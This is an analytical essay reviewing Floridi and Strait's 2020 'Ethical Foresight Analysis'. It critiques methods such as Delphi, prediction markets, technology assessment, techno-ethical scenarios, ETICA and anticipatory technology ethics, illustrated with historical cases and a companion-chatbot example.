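# Floridi and Strait's Ethical Foresight Analysis

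## The 2020 article and the ideas it starts from

Ethical foresight analysis (EFA) is the attempt to work out, by some structured method, which ethical issues a new technology may raise while people are still developing it. Floridi and Strait (2020), in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, gave this name to a group of methods with roots in the government and business forecasting of the 1950s. Their article appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines*. They reviewed six families of method, found limits in all of them when technology companies are the users, and called for a new one. The six are:

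- group forecasting, which includes Delphi (a facilitator questions experts anonymously over several rounds) and prediction markets (traders buy and sell contracts on whether an event will happen);
- technology assessment (TA), the systematic study of a technology's likely effects on society;
- ethical technology assessment (eTA), a continuing dialogue with developers, with a nine-item ethical checklist as its guide;
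- techno-ethical scenarios (TES), written futures in which technology and morality change each other;
- ETICA, the method of an EU-funded project that collected and ranked the ethical issues of emerging information technologies;
- anticipatory technology ethics (ATE), which looks for issues separately in a technology, in its products and in their uses.

### Authors, selection and funding

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, worked at the time at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Andrew Strait gave the same Oxford address. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that he later joined, Strait had written and applied Google's content moderation policies on subjects such as hate speech, terrorist content and child safety. He also managed internal AI ethics initiatives at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

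Floridi and Strait chose their methods through a literature review in early 2018, looking for those other researchers cited most. They give no search terms, databases or citation counts, so nobody can repeat the selection or see which methods narrowly missed it. They say the list is incomplete. They added one method, Designing by Debate, which brings neglected stakeholders into repeated cycles of discussion, only because a peer reviewer pointed it out. It dated from 2018, and a search for much-cited methods tends to miss new ones.

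Floridi and Strait disclose funding from PETRAS, a British research hub on the Internet of Things, and from a Facebook academic grant in 2018. The Facebook grant is relevant because they go on to recommend a method suited to firms like Facebook, though they also use Facebook's own dating app as an example of a product with unusual ethical risks. They still write from the viewpoint of a company that has to run a review, and they count slowness and loss of secrecy against a method, as well as failure to find ethical problems.

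### The definition and its terms

Floridi and Strait take their definition of EFA almost entirely from the Dutch philosopher Philip Brey. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, Brey (2012) defined the ethics of emerging technology as the study of ethical issues during research, development and first introduction, by anticipating "possible future devices, applications, and social consequences". Floridi and Strait quote this with small changes of wording, and they replace "the study of" ethical issues with "forecasting" them.

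That substitution narrows the subject, because Brey had two approaches in mind. In what he calls the generic approach, an ethicist examines only the features that nearly every product of a technology will share. For example, people could foresee early on that nuclear energy would produce radioactive waste, whatever form the reactors took. In the forecasting approach, the ethicist predicts particular devices, such as nanoparticles that carry a drug to one part of the body, and asks what effects their use would have. Brey preferred forecasting because it catches more issues, though some of the products it describes will never be made. Generic analysis fits awkwardly under a definition limited to forecasting, yet Brey judged much of the ethical analysis in ETICA to be generic.

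Brey also supplied the terms for what an analyst looks at:

- A *technology* is a family of related techniques, such as nuclear technology or robotics.
- An *artefact* is something that engineers build from it, such as a reactor or a service robot.
- An *application* is a particular use or configuration of an artefact: the same service robot might do household chores or assist a disabled person.

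Floridi and Strait widen "artefact" to include digital services and platforms, which suits software firms better than Brey's "physical configuration". They count an artefact as *emerging* while it is being researched, designed, developed or tested. This includes beta testing, so a product with thousands of trial users can still qualify.

### Uncertainty, and the case of the bicycle

Brey called uncertainty the central problem of the field. Nobody may know during basic research what devices will follow, and even when designs exist during development, nobody knows which ones society will accept or how people will use them. Floridi and Strait explain this difficulty using concepts from science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies shape each other. Researchers in that field hold that developers alone do not determine what a product is for. For example, people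 once expected the telephone to be used mainly for broadcasting music.

Their longer example, the bicycle, comes from Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). In this account, a *relevant social group* consists of people or organisations who attach the same meaning to an artefact. An artefact has *interpretive flexibility* when it can mean different things to different groups, with consequences for its design. In the 1870s and 1880s, athletic young men rode the high-wheeled bicycle for sport. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so the only way to go faster at a given pedalling rate was to use a larger wheel. Makers kept enlarging it, and the Rudge Ordinary of 1892 had a 56-inch wheel. Women and elderly men saw the bicycle as a machine that threw its rider over the handlebar when it hit a stone. Some designers responded to that complaint by lowering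 the front wheel and moving the saddle back, as in Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879.

Pinch and Bijker include opponents among the relevant groups. Some "anti-cyclists" threw stones at riders or pushed sticks into their wheels, so the bicycle clearly meant something to them. Floridi and Strait describe the groups as people who "co-opt" a technology for their own needs, which fits users much better than opponents. A company that took this description literally would interview its customers but miss the people who oppose its product.

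*Stabilisation* is the gradual settling of a design, and *closure* comes when the relevant groups regard the problems around it as solved. The air tyre reached what Pinch and Bijker call closure by redefinition of the problem. Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists did not think vibration was a problem, the public found the tyre ridiculous, and most engineers thought it a monstrosity. When racers used it on the track, it beat all rivals, and both the cyclists and the public accepted it as a way to go fast. By 1898, after nineteen years, "safety bicycle" had a single meaning, a bicycle with low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres.

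In Floridi and Strait's retelling, the process ends with different frames for different groups and a shared tyre that served both speed and comfort. They are right about the divergence, but they leave out the convergence on a single machine and play down the tyre's change of purpose, which are the instructive parts for foresight. An analyst who had interviewed every group at the start would have recorded much ridicule of the tyre and one inventor's interest in vibration, but little to suggest that the tyre would be used for racing.

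Closure can also leave a danger in place. The makers of the "Facile" bicycle advertised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and forward riding position were hazards. Such advertising can end a controversy if it persuades enough people, so someone could forecast the public debate correctly and still forecast the harm poorly.

### Three levels of moral change

Pinch and Bijker list a change in attitudes to women in trousers as one possible solution to the conflict over what women should wear on a high-wheeled bicycle. Floridi and Strait see such shifts as a second source of uncertainty, since a product may change the standards by which people judge it. They imagine a smartphone app that diagnoses illness from health data. Users might reject it as an invasion of privacy, or its benefits might lead them to come to regard health data as less sensitive.

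Floridi and Strait sort such changes into three levels taken from *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding, 2010), which criticized earlier methods for ignoring how morality itself develops. *Macro* change is slow change in a society's abstract principles. *Meso* change affects institutional rules and practices, such as the use of informed consent in privacy policies. *Micro* change occurs in local disputes that people constantly renegotiate. *Retooling Techno-Moral Scenarios* (Arnaldi, 2018) uses the term "moral regimes" for the meso-level practices, rules and procedures in which institutions embed abstract principles. These regimes determine what obligations people have to one another.

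The contraceptive pill affected morality at a similar set of levels together, according to the account of the theory in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022). In this account, the pill strengthened general values such as reproductive autonomy at the expense of chastity. It also introduced a mid-level principle, the right of access to contraception, and changed particular judgements, such as whether to approve of an acquaintance who had sex outside marriage.

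Floridi and Strait assert that successful methods forecast micro changes more reliably than meso or macro ones, because the ethicist faces fewer unknowns. They cite no test of this, and their own definitions give some reason to doubt it. If abstract principles change extremely slowly, "no change" is a fairly safe macro forecast over the few years that matter to a product launch, whereas change is frequent in local disputes. Their claim is more plausible for forecasts decades ahead.

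Nickel and colleagues raise a further difficulty for the theory behind the levels. Moral routines can change without public dispute, and a technology can cause dispute before anyone has used it, merely because it has become possible. Google Glass, the camera-equipped spectacles, led to several coexisting conceptions of privacy rather than a single transition from an old norm to a new one. They argue that the mark of real disruption is that people become unsure which values apply or how to apply them. A firm can therefore correctly predict a change of norm and still not know whether to expect a dispute.

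### What a firm's ethical review is for

According to Floridi and Strait, companies' ethical reviews often try both to establish a product's ethical, political and social effects and to find practical ways to reduce the harm, such as changing a feature, redesigning the research or cancelling the project. Unlike lawyers, who can check a product against the wording of existing law, ethical reviewers have no set text to work from. They must first say what the moral harms are, and then how those harms may change.

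Floridi had earlier given a reason why legal review alone is not enough. In *Technoscience and Ethics Foresight*, a three-page editor's letter, Floridi (2014) welcomed a recommendation from the science advisory council of the European Commission's president that ethical foresight be a priority. He argued that moral judgements shape public opinion, which limits what is politically feasible and ultimately what the law can enforce. On this view, a company that checks only current law considers only the last step in this process. He wanted ethics present "from day one", when changing course is easiest. This is sensible advice, but it runs into Brey's problem, because people know least about the eventual product at the start.

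In the 2020 article, Floridi and Strait also cite Floridi's letter to support the claim that the European Commission and similar bodies use ETICA to guide policy, although the letter never mentions ETICA. The EU did fund the ETICA project, but that does not establish that it uses the method to guide policy.

Floridi and Strait insist that EFA is one tool in a larger ethical review. It helps reviewers anticipate issues, but they still need impact assessments before and after release, focus groups with users, and executives who will act on the results. They also have to choose which moral theory to judge by, since a foresight method can't determine that.

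### What the article adds to Brey's review

Brey reviewed eTA, TES and ETICA before proposing ATE as an improvement on all three, and much of Floridi and Strait's criticism of those three methods follows his. Floridi and Strait added group forecasting and technology assessment to the review, and they scrutinized ATE as they did the other methods.

Floridi and Strait's larger novelty is their criteria for judging methods. Brey asked mainly whether a method would find the right ethical issues by sound means. Floridi and Strait also ask how much it would cost a company, how long it would delay a launch and whether it would leak trade secrets. They say participatory technology assessment gives outsiders the clearest way to be heard, but they rate it lower because this takes time and openness. Both points may be true, but how well a method finds harms is separate from how convenient it is for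 firms. If a method finds harms well but firms dislike using it, the problem is the firms' incentives, and a more convenient method might not find as many harms.

The article closes with five points on which to compare methods. Three have a rough counterpart in Brey's own list of questions.

| Point of comparison | Floridi and Strait's position | Counterpart in Brey |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical theory | No method can choose one; analysts should apply several | How ethicists identify and evaluate issues |
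| Level | Technology, artefact and application, ideally all three | What ethicists should study |
| Source of information | Experts for a whole technology, wider groups for a particular product | How forecasters reach their forecasts |
| Continuity | Repeated work, because single studies date quickly | None |
| Result | One probability or set of guidelines, or several possible futures | None |

Floridi and Strait's advice on ethical theory is the least developed part of their article. Applying several theories will identify more issues, but the firm still has to decide what to do when a utilitarian and a believer in strict duties reach opposite verdicts on the same product. Floridi and Strait leave that decision to the ethicist's reasoned preference. They suggest a company could instead adopt a regional benchmark, such as the guidelines for trustworthy AI that a European Commission expert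 group published in 2019.

Floridi and Strait generalise too far when they write that all the methods they reviewed gather qualitative information on an ongoing basis. Prediction markets produce a price, and ETICA's researchers searched a database of academic texts for statistical links between technologies and ethical concepts. Floridi and Strait themselves say that TES needs no ongoing dialogue. They may well be right that a single study goes out of date quickly when a product keeps changing, but they don't support this by comparing one-off and repeated exercises.

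Floridi and Strait say only that which kind of result is better depends on what the company wants the analysis for. A single probability might help a manager who must decide whether to launch in March, but it would be of little use to an engineer designing safeguards, who would do better with several accounts of how people might misuse the product.

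## Methods that ask experts, developers and the public

Floridi and Strait group Delphi with prediction markets because both combine many people's opinions into a single prediction. This is true of prediction markets and the original Delphi, but the version that ethicists later adapted for moral questions has a different aim.

### Delphi, round by round

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s for a US Air Force project. According to Cotton (2014), in *Ethical Tools*, they wanted experts to think like a Soviet planner, select the best American industrial targets and estimate how many atomic bombs would cut munitions output by a given amount. A classical Delphi works like this:

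1. The organisers choose a panel of experts, who never meet, and ask each of them to predict some quantity.
2. An administrator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the forecasts and the reasons for them.
3. The experts answer again, and may revise their forecasts.
4. When the forecasts hardly change from one round to the next, the administrator stops and averages them.

The result is a number, so classical Delphi is another exception to Floridi and Strait's conclusion that every method they reviewed is qualitative.

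Millar, Thorstensen, Tomkins and colleagues (2007) adapted the Delphi method in *Developing the ethical delphi* to describe the ethical issues that new biotechnologies raise. They worked in an EU-supported project on ethical tools for policymakers. An interim report from that project, Beekman's *Description of Ethical Bio-Technology Assessment Tools for Agriculture and Food Production* (2004), classes Delphi as a procedural tool. Delphi sets rules for how people exchange views but supplies no moral principles, so all the ethical content must come from the panel. If the organisers leave out a group, the method has no checklist that might include that group's concerns.

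The ethical version also maps where participants agree and disagree, as Cotton explains, rather than seeking overall agreement. Floridi and Strait cite Millar and colleagues' work but describe the results as a set of most likely scenarios and criticise Delphi as a consensus method.

An Austrian study, *Getrennt durch die Zukunft?* ("Separated by the future?"; Dürnberger, Kallhoff and Grimm, 2020), applied the ethical version to genome editing in plant breeding. The researchers invited 28 institutions, and 19 experts took part, from bodies including seed companies, a supermarket chain, farmers' organisations and environmental groups. Of the 18 who stated a general attitude, 11 were favourable and 7 unfavourable.

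The first round, in November and December 2018, had seven open questions and fourteen statements that participants rated on a six-point scale. The researchers took these statements from the published debate. For the second round, in January and February 2019, they wrote new statements from the participants' first-round answers, so that each side had to respond to the other's arguments.

Supporters and critics of genome editing both wanted to preserve small-scale farming and to see plant research help with climate change. They disagreed about whether genome editing was compatible with small-scale or organic farming, and about how the law should treat it. In the supporters' ideal 2025, EU law on genetic modification would cover only transgenic plants, which carry a gene from another species, while critics imagined that edited plants would still fall under that law, with clear labels and full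 traceability. Dürnberger and colleagues then considered which of the losing side's criticisms a government should address, whichever way it decided.

That is useful to a ministry, and an average could not have provided it. The study is weaker as foresight, because the participants described their hopes and fears but nobody estimated how likely any of these outcomes was. It mostly describes a dispute that already existed.

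### Does Delphi lead to group-think?

Floridi and Strait argue that if one group of experts understands a technology fundamentally differently from another, a Delphi or a prediction market will "devolve into group-think". This is odd, because group-think usually means that members of a group suppress their doubts to agree. Experts who understand a technology differently are more likely to have nearly the opposite problem, talking past one another.

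Delphi's designers made the answers anonymous partly to limit this kind of pressure, since nobody has to contradict a superior in public. Some pressure remains because participants see what the others think before they answer again, and Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, accept that this may produce conformity. Cotton adds that anonymity is doubtful where the experts already know each other's positions. This could apply in Austria, where the researchers recruited from experts invited to a single discussion event, although the disagreement there survived both rounds.

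Experiments have not shown Delphi to do worse than ordinary discussion. Graefe's *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets* reports a laboratory test with 227 participants, in eleven groups for each method. They answered ten factual questions with percentages, and overall the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi matched face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on the other two. We can learn little about moral disagreement from this result, because the researchers could look up the correct answers, but it counts against a general charge of group-think.

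Averaging cancels errors only if some people guess too high and others too low. If a whole panel errs in the same direction, another round will not necessarily correct the error. Estimates of timing also matter, because a panel that expects a capability in five years is unlikely to spend this year discussing how people might abuse it.

A better objection is that a company can't keep an unreleased product secret if it asks outsiders about it. But the Austrian researchers asked about a whole family of techniques, which didn't require revealing any trade secrets. A firm could do the same for, say, face recognition, though it would miss problems specific to its own product.

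Cost is less of an obstacle to using Delphi than Floridi and Strait's general complaint about qualitative methods implies. Green and colleagues, whom they cite when describing Delphi, call it "relatively simple and cheap to implement". But companies seem to have had little practice using it on ethical questions. San-Jose and Retolaza (2016), in *Is the Delphi method valid for business ethics?*, found that nobody had used Delphi in business ethics, although they thought it could contribute there.

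Cotton's main objection is that a panel of experts doesn't represent the people a technology affects, and that scientists and ethicists have no special moral authority over them. This seems to me the most serious of these criticisms, because fixing it requires choosing a different panel rather than improving the procedure.

### How a price becomes a probability

In an invented example of how trading produces a probability, a contract pays $1 if a regulator fines a certain firm over its new hiring software by 31 December 2027, and nothing otherwise. The contract currently costs 20 cents.

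A trader who thinks there is a 35% chance of a fine values the contract at 0.35 × $1, or 35 cents, and expects to gain 15 cents by buying at 20 cents. Another trader, who puts the chance at 10%, expects to gain 10 cents by selling at the same price. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. If the price levels off at 20 cents, an observer can read it as a combined estimate of about 20%. This is only approximate, because a rich trader can move the price more than a poorer one who knows more.

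A prediction market works only if everyone can tell, on the closing date, whether to pay. A bet on a fine meets this condition because a fine is a public, dated decision, but there is no such test for whether software is unjust. Two traders could agree about every applicant the software rejected and still disagree about whether it treated them unjustly. The organisers could appoint a panel to decide, but the price would then be a forecast of the panel's ruling.

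The contract on the fine measures enforcement, so if the regulator is short of staff, the price may be close to zero however badly the software treats people. The firm could add other contracts, for example on whether an audit will find that the software rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. But someone must first think of that harm and decide that it matters. A market can estimate the likelihood of problems that people have already identified, but it does not identify new ones, which is much of what EFA is for.

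Secrecy matters less for prediction markets than Floridi and Strait suggest, since they report that Google and Microsoft have used internal ones to predict launch dates. But only employees can trade in an internal market, so the rejected job applicants have no part in it.

### The flu market in Iowa

Floridi and Strait acknowledge that there is no recorded use of prediction markets to forecast the ethical outcomes of a technology. They then claim that the health care industry has used these markets "widely" to predict "potential ethical issues". Their only source, *Use of prediction markets to forecast infectious disease activity* (Polgreen, Nelson and Neumann, 2007), is about the spread of disease.

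Polgreen and colleagues set up a prediction market in Iowa for the 2004–05 influenza season. According to Medical Xpress' *Prediction markets accurately forecast influenza activity* (2006), 61 health care workers traded shares whose value depended on the level of flu activity that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported for the state. The idea was that these workers see illness early and no existing system collects what they know quickly enough. The team suggested that such markets could inform treatment, prevention and policy, and help refine disease surveillance. The traders forecast only flu activity, not the ethical consequences of such decisions.

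The word "widely" is no better supported. The economist Forrest Nelson, who co-wrote the paper, told Scienceline (2007) that when the team first approached federal agencies, the agencies treated the idea as "total crackpot stuff". The flu project had grown out of work for DARPA, the US military's research agency, on a market about events in the Middle East. That work collapsed in 2003 after senators denounced it as a "fantasy league terror game". A technology firm could likewise cause a scandal by letting employees bet on whether its product would hurt people.

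### Technology assessment

Technology assessment began as advice to governments. Stelzer (2020), in *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering*, describes its main task as early warning, so that politicians could act in time. It later split into several forms. Floridi and Strait distinguish four, and treat real-time assessment as a close relative:

| Form | Who takes part | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
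| Classical | A central group of experts | A report that warns decision-makers of threats |
| Participatory | A broad range of relevant social groups | Options that the participants reached democratically or by consensus |
| Argumentative | People in a continuing public debate | Repeated refinements of the technology |
| Constructive | Citizens and stakeholders, from the start of development | A design that has ethical considerations built in |
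| Real-time | Consumers, through surveys, polls and focus groups | Advice on what to build, and a record of how moral opinion shifts |

The constructive form draws heavily on the research tradition behind the bicycle study. Its supporters believe that nobody can objectively determine in advance how a technology will affect society, so they try to influence the design while it is still flexible.

Floridi and Strait think that technology assessment is good at building ethical principles into products, but less good at identifying which issues will arise. A British climate engineering project called SPICE gives some reason to doubt the claim about identifying issues. In 2011 its scientists planned to raise a pipe one kilometre into the air on a balloon, to test a possible way of delivering sunlight-reflecting particles to the stratosphere. Stelzer recounts that a panel of natural scientists,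 engineers, social scientists and an adviser to an environmental group reviewed the plan against five criteria. The panel was satisfied that the test was safe and legal, but asked for more work on communication, future applications and the public's views.

The researchers then consulted more widely, and over fifty civil-society organisations signed a petition to cancel the project. It also emerged that a scientist involved had applied for a patent on similar technology. The team called off the flight in May 2012.

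The organisers invited the public to take part and the launch never happened, which is the kind of outcome Floridi and Strait think a company would fear. Stelzer also sees the case as a warning, and argues that experts should go back to doing the assessment while climate engineering is at such an early stage. Stakeholders may disagree about what the problem is, and powerful participants can define it for everyone else.

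But the process worked rather well as a way of finding ethical issues. People disputed whether field tests of this kind should go ahead before there were rules to govern them. Hardly anyone objected to the physical effects of a balloon and a pipe, so a safety check would have missed the dispute. The delay resulted from taking the objection to ungoverned tests seriously, so it is strange to count it simply as a defect of the method.

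### Designing by Debate

Floridi and Strait are more hopeful about Designing by Debate, which combines constructive assessment with a way of informing stakeholders about a policy area. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Map the existing rules and solutions that bear on the problem.
2. Map the stakeholders who ought to take part, especially those whom others usually ignore.
3. Hold intensive meetings in person, with online follow-up, to collect everyone's views.
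4. Check the results and combine them.

A full cycle takes a lot of resources, so the method allows an organisation to reuse decision trees from earlier cycles, a standing list of stakeholders and practical guidelines in similar cases later on. Floridi and Strait value this because it would speed up future reviews. However, it weakens the second step, which is the most distinctive part of the method, because a firm that consults last year's list about a new product will overlook anyone whom only the new product affects.

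### Ethical technology assessment

In eTA, which Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2006, an assessor mainly consults developers, interviewing or surveying them repeatedly from early research until well after launch. The assessor uses the concerns that emerge to inform the next version of the design. Palm and Hansson wanted to avoid gazing into a "crystal ball", so the assessor returns every few months and never has to forecast very far ahead.

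A checklist of nine subjects guides the conversations:

- how information spreads and who uses it
- who gains power or control over others
- changes in how people meet and keep in touch
- privacy
- sustainability
- human reproduction
- justice, including the position of women and minorities
- relations between countries
- effects on human values

The assessor checks whether the technology's expected features and effects conflict with ethical principles. Since different moral theories may support different responses, the assessor may make several alternative recommendations for the next version.

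Brey objected that the list omits autonomy, human dignity, informed consent and distributive justice. The objection is slightly unfair about distributive justice, since justice appears in the seventh item, and a determined assessor could fit almost anything under "human values". But a checklist is meant to remind people of what they would otherwise forget. For example, the list would prompt a company testing emotion-recognition software on its call-centre staff to ask about privacy and power, but the company might never ask whether staff can refuse without risking their jobs. Brey doubted that a longer list would be enough, and suggested also exploring the moral intuitions of stakeholders or of the analyst.

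Brey also found the method vague about what to learn from developers and how to learn it. Floridi and Strait repeat this complaint and add that continual assessment is expensive when a product keeps changing. They are more concerned that developers may undervalue or miss problems that are obvious to outsiders. Palm and Hansson call for the views of other stakeholders but give no practical way to get them. According to Brey, eTA also draws on existing technology assessment studies for information about a technology's social consequences, a source Floridi and Strait say less about. These studies help with familiar technologies, but a new product may not have any.

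Federica Lucivero's variant, which Floridi and Strait call Ethics of Emerging Technologies, draws on a wider range of sources. The analyst studies what developers, regulators, users, the media and others in the industry expect of a technology, including whether they think it feasible, usable and desirable. A group can be right about feasibility but wrong about desirability. For example, engineers may correctly expect that a sensor can detect falls in an old person's home, but wrongly assume that the person would want it in the bedroom.

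Much of the evidence comes from marketing material, spokespeople's comments, project managers' views and regulators' assessments of similar products. Floridi and Strait expect the variant to share eTA's problems of time and of choosing a moral framework. They don't mention that it better protects secrecy, because an analyst can read published documents without telling anyone about the new product. Those documents need careful handling, though, because marketing material describes what a company wants buyers to believe, and people harmed by a product they never use may have published nothing about it.

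## Methods that construct possible futures

Users of the remaining three methods in Floridi and Strait's review describe products that may not exist yet and ask what would be wrong with them or who would object. TES has the broadest scope, because its users try to describe future moral opinion as well as future devices.

### Techno-ethical scenarios

Planners used scenarios long before TES appeared, but 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, lists three common faults in those earlier scenarios. They usually relied on technologists' assessments and treated moral and social questions haphazardly. They described futures without disputes. They also left people's moral beliefs unchanged, as if technology did not influence them.

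Boenink and her colleagues designed TES to anticipate what they call soft impacts, such as changes in norms, identities or responsibilities. Arnaldi contrasts these with hard impacts, which are measurable, have a direct cause and do undisputed harm. A medical implant leaking poison is a hard impact, while employers coming to expect staff to have an implant that keeps them alert is a soft one, and people will disagree about whether it is harmful.

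The scenario that Boenink and her colleagues wrote concerns medical experiments on people in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030, as molecular medicine develops. They follow three steps:

1. *Sketch the moral landscape.* The analyst describes the technology, the beliefs and rules that currently apply to it, and how people settled earlier disputes. In the Dutch case this meant the existing ethical rules for human experiments, their history, and advances in areas such as stem cells and data mining.
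2. *Generate possible controversies.* For this the analyst uses NEST-ethics, a catalogue of the arguments people have used in past disputes about new and emerging science and technology.
3. *Construct closure.* The analyst judges which resolution of the controversy is most plausible.

The analyst can then repeat the second and third steps, starting from the new moral situation, to reach further into the future.

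NEST-ethics has three sub-steps: list the promises people make for the technology, list the objections, and work out how each side would answer the other. In an invented example, hospitals give patients molecular sensors and pool the readings for research. Supporters promise that each patient's readings will improve the next patient's treatment. Critics object that the readings are unreliable, and that patients agreed to be treated rather than studied. Supporters reply that anyone can opt out, and critics answer that those who do will get worse care. Supporters might then argue that people who benefit from others' data owe their own in return. If people accept that argument, a duty to take part in low-risk research will partly replace the existing requirement of consent.

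In Floridi and Strait's version of the second sub-step, the analyst asks only whether the technology is feasible and does what its makers promise. Brey's account also includes objections about rights, harms, obligations, fair distribution and the good life. A hospital using the narrower version would check whether the sensors were accurate but might not consider consent until the third sub-step, if at all.

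Technology can also strengthen an existing value. In *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality*, Stemerding, Swierstra and Boenink (2010) applied TES to tests for genetic susceptibility to common diseases. Their scenario begins with the history of population screening and ends with a future in which taking such a test is increasingly a private decision, which reinforces people's claims to self-determination.

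### One likely future or several

Floridi and Strait say that TES seeks the single most likely scenario. They have some grounds for this, since the third step is to find the most plausible resolution, and the Dutch and genetic-testing studies each present one scenario. But Arnaldi says that scenarios are not forecasts of the most likely future, and quotes Boenink's advice that authors may construct two or more closures and develop a different future from each. The stated purpose of the Boenink paper is to broaden social and political deliberation, which several scenarios would serve better than one.

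Floridi and Strait give an example in which self-driving cars change urban planning, which changes how people judge driving a petrol car, which changes insurance and accident law, which changes ideas of responsibility for negligence and death. If each of these four changes had a 70% chance of following from the previous step, the whole chain would have a probability of about 24% (0.7⁴). A company would be unwise to plan for it as the expected future, but as one of several scenarios it could prompt an insurer to ask who pays for an accident when a car has no driver.

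Floridi and Strait also call EFA methods iterative, but when a TES analyst repeats the steps, an imagined morality has changed rather than the product.

Brey mainly objects that TES predicts which issues people will argue about and how they will settle them, when an ethicist should find out which issues matter and what would be right. People may never argue about a serious wrong if the technology is too complex or opaque for them to notice it. They may also argue fiercely about a supposed danger that is based on a misunderstanding. According to Arnaldi, the inventors of TES deliberately separate describing moral change from evaluating it. That is reasonable as long as someone evaluates it. A firm that only writes the scenario may learn how to avoid a scandal but not whether it is treating people badly.

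Floridi and Strait add that an analyst who looks too closely at past disputes may miss new concerns, especially those of groups absent from the earlier literature. They are right, but as Arnaldi explains, relying on precedent stops the writer from inventing whatever future makes the best story.

### ETICA

ETICA's researchers wanted a broad overview of the ethical issues that information technologies would raise in the medium term. In the *identification* stage, they extracted ethical issues from what governments, scientists and companies had written about each technology. Separately, they used bibliometric analysis, the statistical study of publications, to find which ethical concepts academic authors associated with which technologies. Floridi and Strait describe the two as a single bibliometric analysis of government, academic and public reports.

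The researchers entered the results in a matrix of technologies, expected products and issues. Brey explains that a matrix for robots might cover household servants, companions and soldiers, each with its own problems. It would also include general issues, such as the threat to privacy from a robot's sensors and responsibility for its autonomous actions.

In the *evaluation* stage, a working group examined the issues from the perspectives of law, gender, institutional ethics and technology assessment, and then ranked them. The issues included privacy, autonomy, data protection and digital divides. The technologies included ambient intelligence (computing built into people's surroundings), virtual and augmented reality, the future internet, robotics and artificial intelligence. In the *governance* stage, the group used the ranking to advise policymakers, for example to set up forums for stakeholders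 and make ethics part of technology research.

Brey doubted the sources because many of the government and company texts, and most of the academic ones, had no basis in systematic futures research. The academic texts often came from ethics and computer science journals. The researchers assumed that the biases of single studies would matter less in a large collection, but fifty articles that repeat one company's optimistic forecast provide no more evidence than the forecast itself. The bibliometric search also favours topics that academics already write about. Privacy has such a large literature that it will appear beside almost any information technology, but the search will miss harms that nobody has named.

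Brey granted that ETICA did some independent foresight research to validate some of the predictions. Floridi and Strait repeat his criticism without this concession, and write that nobody individually verified the sources. They also complain that ETICA's advice is too general to act on, and quote a recommendation to recognise that ethical issues depend on context. An engineer could do little with that recommendation, but ETICA's advice was for policymakers, and a ministry can act on some of it, for example by setting up a forum.

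### Anticipatory technology ethics

Floridi and Strait credit ATE to Brey and Deborah Johnson, although Brey presents it as his own approach and does not cite her. Brey took its three levels (technology, artefact and application) from a very similar scheme in ETICA and specified in more detail what to look for at each.

A whole technology, or a type of artefact, can raise an issue for three reasons:

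- Its nature is controversial. Some people think that manipulating DNA violates the natural order, whatever it is for.
- Nearly every use has the same bad consequence, as when petrol cars emit greenhouse gases.
- Some possible uses are so dangerous that they call the whole thing into question, as the bomb did for nuclear technology.

At the application level, the analyst fixes details such as who uses the artefact, where and for how long. Brey sorts the resulting issues by whether they concern the purpose of the use, side effects on users, or the rights of non-users. Floridi and Strait replace the last two groups with "unintended uses", such as terrorists making propaganda with video software, and collateral outcomes, such as the software becoming too expensive for poor film-makers. Their version draws attention to misuse, which companies need to consider. But it no longer has a clear place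 for the kind of side effect Brey had in mind, such as a drug harming some of the patients who take it as intended.

The levels also require different sources. Brey has the ethicist consult engineers to learn what a technology is and which techniques it may come to include. To forecast artefacts and applications, the ethicist starts with existing forecasts and technology assessments, then consults a wider group that includes historians, sociologists and marketing experts. Company documents and even science fiction can supply ideas, if someone then checks whether they are feasible.

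Floridi and Strait misreport the first of these. They write that technical experts should be consulted because they are best placed to understand the ethical issues, whereas Brey wanted engineers to explain the technology so that ethicists could look for the issues. A company that followed the article would ask its developers to judge their own work, a weakness that Floridi and Strait criticise in eTA. As an example of expert foresight, they cite *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The survey is largely about what machines will be able to do and when, so it fits Brey's use of engineers better than Floridi and Strait's.

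Brey's own division also has a weak point at the technology level, where he thinks engineers can probably tell an ethicist everything necessary. One of his three reasons for concern at that level is that a technology may lead to terrible applications, and he says elsewhere that forecasting applications takes a wider range of experts.

Once the forecasts are ready, the ethical analysis has two main stages. In *identification*, the analyst compares each forecast with a four-part checklist of harms, rights, justice, and well-being and the common good. To make a value testable, the analyst states what would have to be true for people to enjoy it. If privacy is the right to control access to information about oneself, the test is whether the product's users will have that control. Brey would add stakeholders' moral views to this checklist, as he would to eTA's, and he also recommends searching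 the literature.

In *evaluation*, the analyst asks how serious each issue is, how likely it is to become significant in society, and how it conflicts with other values. Brey then offers three optional stages: feeding the results back into the design, assigning responsibilities, and advising governments. Floridi and Strait do not describe these stages, even though the stages would give a company the practical results that the two found lacking in ETICA.

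### A companion chatbot at three levels

Suppose a company plans a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. An ATE analysis might begin like this:

| Level | What the analyst examines | Possible issues |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: language models | Software that produces fluent text after training on huge amounts of human writing | People mistake fluency for understanding; the training text contains private information; criminals impersonate real people |
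| Artefact: the companion chatbot | A product that stores what users tell it and gives affectionate replies at any hour | Simulated affection; an archive of intimate confessions; a commercial motive to keep users talking |
| Application: particular uses | A widower talks to it every night; a 14-year-old asks it about self-harm | The widower stops seeing his friends; the child gets dangerous advice; users pass on other people's secrets |

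Engineers could explain the stored conversations but may know little about widowers, so the company would also need people who study loneliness, or widowers themselves.

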